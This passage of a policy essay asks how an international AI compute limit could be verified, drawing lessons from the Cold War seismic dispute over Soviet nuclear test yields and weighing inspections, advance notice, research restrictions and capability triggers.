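An analyst who leaves out the bias correction for geology assumes that Soviet rock is like Nevada's. An observer who leaves out g, the last term here, similarly assumes that a developer's software hasn't changed.

But the hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the old, cold rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so a bomb of the same yield produced a larger signal in Kazakhstan. American scientists had seen this effect on their own territory in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

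*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives the Nevada relation between yield (q) and magnitude (M) for large explosions as log10(q) = 1.25 × M − 4.95. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2. The table shows the yields this formula gives after subtracting different bias corrections from that magnitude.

| Bias correction | Corrected magnitude | Estimated yield |
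|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official US value from 1977 | 6.00 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 5.85 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's value for Kazakhstan | 5.75 | 173 kilotons |

Evernden and Marsh reached 0.45 in two ways. Some seismic waves travel along the Earth's surface and mostly avoid the hot rock, so their strength gives a separate estimate of the yield. The arrival times of waves through the deep rock also show how much energy it absorbs. Agreement between these methods was stronger evidence than extra readings of the original kind. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains why. Three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of 2, are together accurate to within a factor of 1.5, but combining them reduces only random error, so an error in the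 correction for geology would remain.

The remaining excess over 150 kilotons didn't prove cheating either. Evernden and Marsh note that a small error in the curve or a difference in the rock could explain it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, and that about as many American tests did when analysts applied the same methods. If a country tests exactly at the limit, about half of its tests will seem to exceed it.

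### How the error became an accusation

In 1977, a US Air Force scientific panel accepted that the formula needed a bias correction, but recommended only about half the value that the data supported. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating the size of Soviet tests. The smaller correction reduced the chance of missing a violation, but raised the chance of mistaking a legal test for an illegal one.

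From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. People who alleged cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, but the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes found that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons.

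Officials also misused the uncertainty in the measurements. They told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300, although a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of giving a reading that low. In 1988, the director of the US arms control agency said that the government couldn't verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and cited this as the reason for calling violations likely. An imprecise measurement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should barely change the observer's opinion.

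Van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest, since the institutions that judged whether the treaty was verifiable opposed further limits on testing. *Lies that stopped a test ban* goes further, asserting that the accusations were known to be false from the start. Most of these accounts come from critics of the accusations, and they are not all independent, because van der Vink also directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. More surprisingly, a statistical study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

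In a joint experiment in August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Americans used CORRTEX, a method in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which seemed to show a US violation. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. US officials insisted the test was legal, and the CORRTEX readings were compatible with that because the method's stated error was 30%.

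Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two kinds of seismic wave to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion on 14 September. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, calculated 118 kilotons using four stations within 750 kilometres. With suitable methods, seismologists could evidently tell that a test was well below the limit.

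The two countries could have cleared up much of the dispute earlier by exchanging yields and geological data, but the treaty's protocol required this only after ratification. The US Senate delayed ratification partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough, so the exchange that would have improved the measurements didn't take place until June 1988. The Bush administration dropped the word "likely" from its 1990 report. The treaty was ratified that December, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the success of the joint experiments.

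### Limits of the parallel

A correction for Kazakhstan remains valid from one test to the next because rock changes over millions of years, whereas a developer can change its software however it likes with every model. The nearest equivalent to a calibration explosion is a training run that inspectors measure, but that would show the efficiency of only one training method.

A country also can't easily hide a 150-kiloton explosion, whereas a developer can keep a model in-house or publish only some of its scores. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic bomb by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. According to a Modern War Institute at West Point essay on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, nothing similar is likely to reveal when a rival crosses a critical threshold in AI.

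The stakes may differ too. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a twofold uncertainty because they thought a single undetected test above the limit would bring little military advantage. Some strategists believe a single AI project could be decisive, and this belief largely determines how they would respond to a jump.

### Treating a jump as a presumptive breach

The probability needed to justify a response depends on what mistakes would cost. If L is the loss from leaving a real breach unanswered and W is the loss from acting against a compliant developer, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a breach exceeds

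W / (W + L)

If missing a breach is ten times as bad as a wrongful response, the threshold for acting is a 9% probability of a breach. In the illustration, a government would then act after the jump, when the probability is 17%, but not after the retest, when it is 6%.

The case for acting immediately is that L may be enormous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone.

 

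Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that if AI systems took over AI research and sped it up tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. At that pace, inspectors who spent six months establishing the facts might report too late. They expect states to sabotage threatening projects instead of waiting, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Possible steps range from espionage and covert tampering to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. The paper's argument about delay is the best one available for treating a rise in test scores as proof of a breach, though the paper doesn't propose doing that.

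AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) replies that states can't observe each other's progress well enough for this. The United States might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it was racing ahead and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. The United States might also miss a powerful new model design. Fear of such mistakes adds to the danger, because a state that expects an attack has a reason to strike first. The espionage needed for better observation could also cause a crisis, since a spy who monitors a rival's research can steal it.

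The argument has another weakness. If a missed breach is a hundred times as harmful as a wrongful response, the formula puts the threshold at 1%, below the observer's starting probability of 5%. Acting against every developer would then be justified before any jump occurred. For the jump to make a difference, the observer must give substantial weight to the harm of acting wrongly, and for sabotage between nuclear powers that harm could be as great as the harm of delay.

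A milder presumption would only shift the burden of proof. After a jump, the developer would have to show within a few weeks that it had complied, or suspend large training runs. This is much safer than sabotage and rewards developers that keep good records. But in the illustration, 190 of the 230 developers with a jump are innocent, and a company with hundreds of thousands of chips may be unable to account for every chip. Developers might also hide their best results, and then nobody would see the jumps that could warn of a breach.

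### Using a jump only to start an inspection

An unnecessary inspection does far less harm than an unnecessary attack, so a low probability of a breach is enough to justify an inspection. If 20 compliant developers each had a 20% chance of a jump in a given year, inspectors would investigate about four of them unnecessarily. An agreement could survive that, but it probably couldn't survive four unnecessary acts of sabotage a year.

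An inspection can also change the odds much more than the jump did. Suppose it detects 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of compliant developers. A positive finding then has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the probability of a breach from 17% to 79%, while a clean result lowers it to about 2%. A positive finding would still leave about a one-in-five chance that the developer is innocent, so a government would want to confirm it before imposing severe penalties.

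Hendrycks and colleagues partly support this approach. They say the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, which would help it tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also suggest AI inspectors could examine a facility and report only whether it complied. AI Frontiers objects that such tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late, and that a sudden breakthrough could outpace any inspection.

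The most serious difficulty is that an inspection may be too slow. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to pause large training runs during the inspection, though a pause doesn't help if the dangerous model already exists. Rivals could also use jumps as a pretext to examine one another's secrets, which is another reason to begin with the least revealing checks. Despite these problems, an inspection seems the most defensible response to a jump, because a jump is a warning but not proof of a breach.

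### Watching computation alone

An agreement could also have inspectors ignore capability and look only at chips, power and training records, since the limit concerns training compute. No one would have to estimate software progress, and a developer that found a better algorithm would not come under suspicion for it. Hendrycks and colleagues call compute the most robust indicator of AI capability and cite a correlation of over 95% between training compute and benchmark performance.

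That correlation is of limited help in a dispute like the one in the running example, which is about a factor of six. When models differ in compute by many orders of magnitude, the correlation can be very high even if individual models are several times more efficient than the trend.

AI Frontiers argues that chips, compute and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, and that states should also watch algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. Its example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. R1 shows that a state watching only compute can be surprised by what a rival's model can do, but not that it would miss a breach, because R1's estimated training compute is below the imaginary ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. Evidence about compute is mainly useful for judging whether a developer broke the limit, which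 is a separate question from whether its model is dangerous.

Capability jumps are useful evidence even for detecting breaches. A secret run on unregistered chips might leave no trace in the accounts, and an unexplained jump could be the only public sign of it. A likelihood ratio of 4 is too weak to show a breach on its own, but it is a good reason to inspect one developer before another.

### Advance notice and falling ceilings

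Rules agreed before any dispute could make a jump easier to interpret. The protocol to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to announce nuclear tests in advance and conduct them at designated sites. AI developers could similarly tell an inspectorate, before a training run, how much improvement they expect and why.

Suppose that compliant developers announce three-quarters of their jumps and violators announce half. In the illustration, 40% of violators and 5% of compliant developers then have an unannounced jump. This likelihood ratio of 8 raises the probability of a breach to 30%, compared with 12% after an announced jump. Announcements no longer help identify violators if violators learn to announce every jump. A notice should therefore include something hard to invent, such as results from the small demonstration runs described earlier, although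 these can mislead in either direction.

Lowering the ceiling as software improves limits what compliant developers can build, but a jump remains ambiguous because one developer's software can still improve much faster than average. The parties would also have to agree on how fast software is improving. To hold capability constant, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^22 in four years if software efficiency improves 3x a year, or in two years if it improves 10x a year.

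For nuclear testing, the Office of Technology Assessment recommended that the parties begin with a limit they could already monitor well, install the equipment needed for a lower one, and reduce the limit as they gained experience. The parties to an AI agreement could review both the ceiling and the estimated rate of software progress at fixed intervals, so that they wouldn't have to settle the rate during a dispute.

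### The MIRI draft and limits on research

A more drastic way to remove innocent explanations is to restrict the research behind them. The most detailed proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) first published in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft treats training runs according to their size:

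| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would be legal only in monitored facilities. At half of peak speed, 16 H100s need about two weeks to perform 10^22 FLOP and four years to perform 10^24, so an unmonitored cluster could not quickly reach the prohibited range. Some existing models were trained with more compute than the upper threshold of 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that the parties could change during negotiations or later.

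The proposal gives several reasons for restricting research as well as training. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so inspectors would have to track clusters a third the size each year to maintain the same control. After two years, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below two chips, and ordinary consumer computers might eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in sudden steps, and the proposal cites an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the necessary compute 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress. Finally, a different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods.

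Under this draft, a developer could no longer clear itself by saying a better algorithm caused the jump. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, and an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of illegal research. A jump would therefore point more strongly to some kind of breach, though not necessarily to a secret training run. Better test scaffolds, longer thinking or leaked answers could still explain it.

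Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would ban only a narrow range of AI research and allow specialised applications such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited work, which would make interviews and whistleblower programmes practical. Governments already restrict some nuclear and chemical weapons research. But AI research needs less distinctive equipment, so a ban would depend heavily on watching people.

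One objection is that the agreement could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk but think the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. Their comparison will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others will see the surveillance of researchers as a definite drawback and the benefit as speculative.

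A cap on research compute would be less intrusive, since inspectors would count chip-hours instead of judging ideas. It would slow software progress but not stop it. Kwa guesses that making researchers about 3.5 times as productive would double the overall output of AI research and development, without counting any increase in compute. AI assistants could therefore still produce unexpected gains under a fixed cap.

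### Capability triggers

An agreement could instead base duties on measured capability. For example, it could require an inspection or a halt in development when a model passed a set score on a hacking test, whatever had caused the improvement. The parties wouldn't need to work out how much of the gain came from training compute and how much from software, and the rule would also cover a dangerous model trained within the compute limit.

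Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would halt at such a point, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt. They expect each side to continue in secret unless there is verification and a threat of force. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so a test may detect it only after the model exists. Inspectors would then have to control how people used the model as well as how developers trained new ones, which is more intrusive than controlling training alone.

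These objections are strongest against an automatic halt. If passing the threshold only starts an inspection, a state gives up less by complying, and a false alarm does less harm. The parties would still need to agree on the scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts in advance, and allow for error near the threshold. The 1974 treaty made a similar allowance. Weapons designers couldn't predict yields exactly, so it tolerated one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year.
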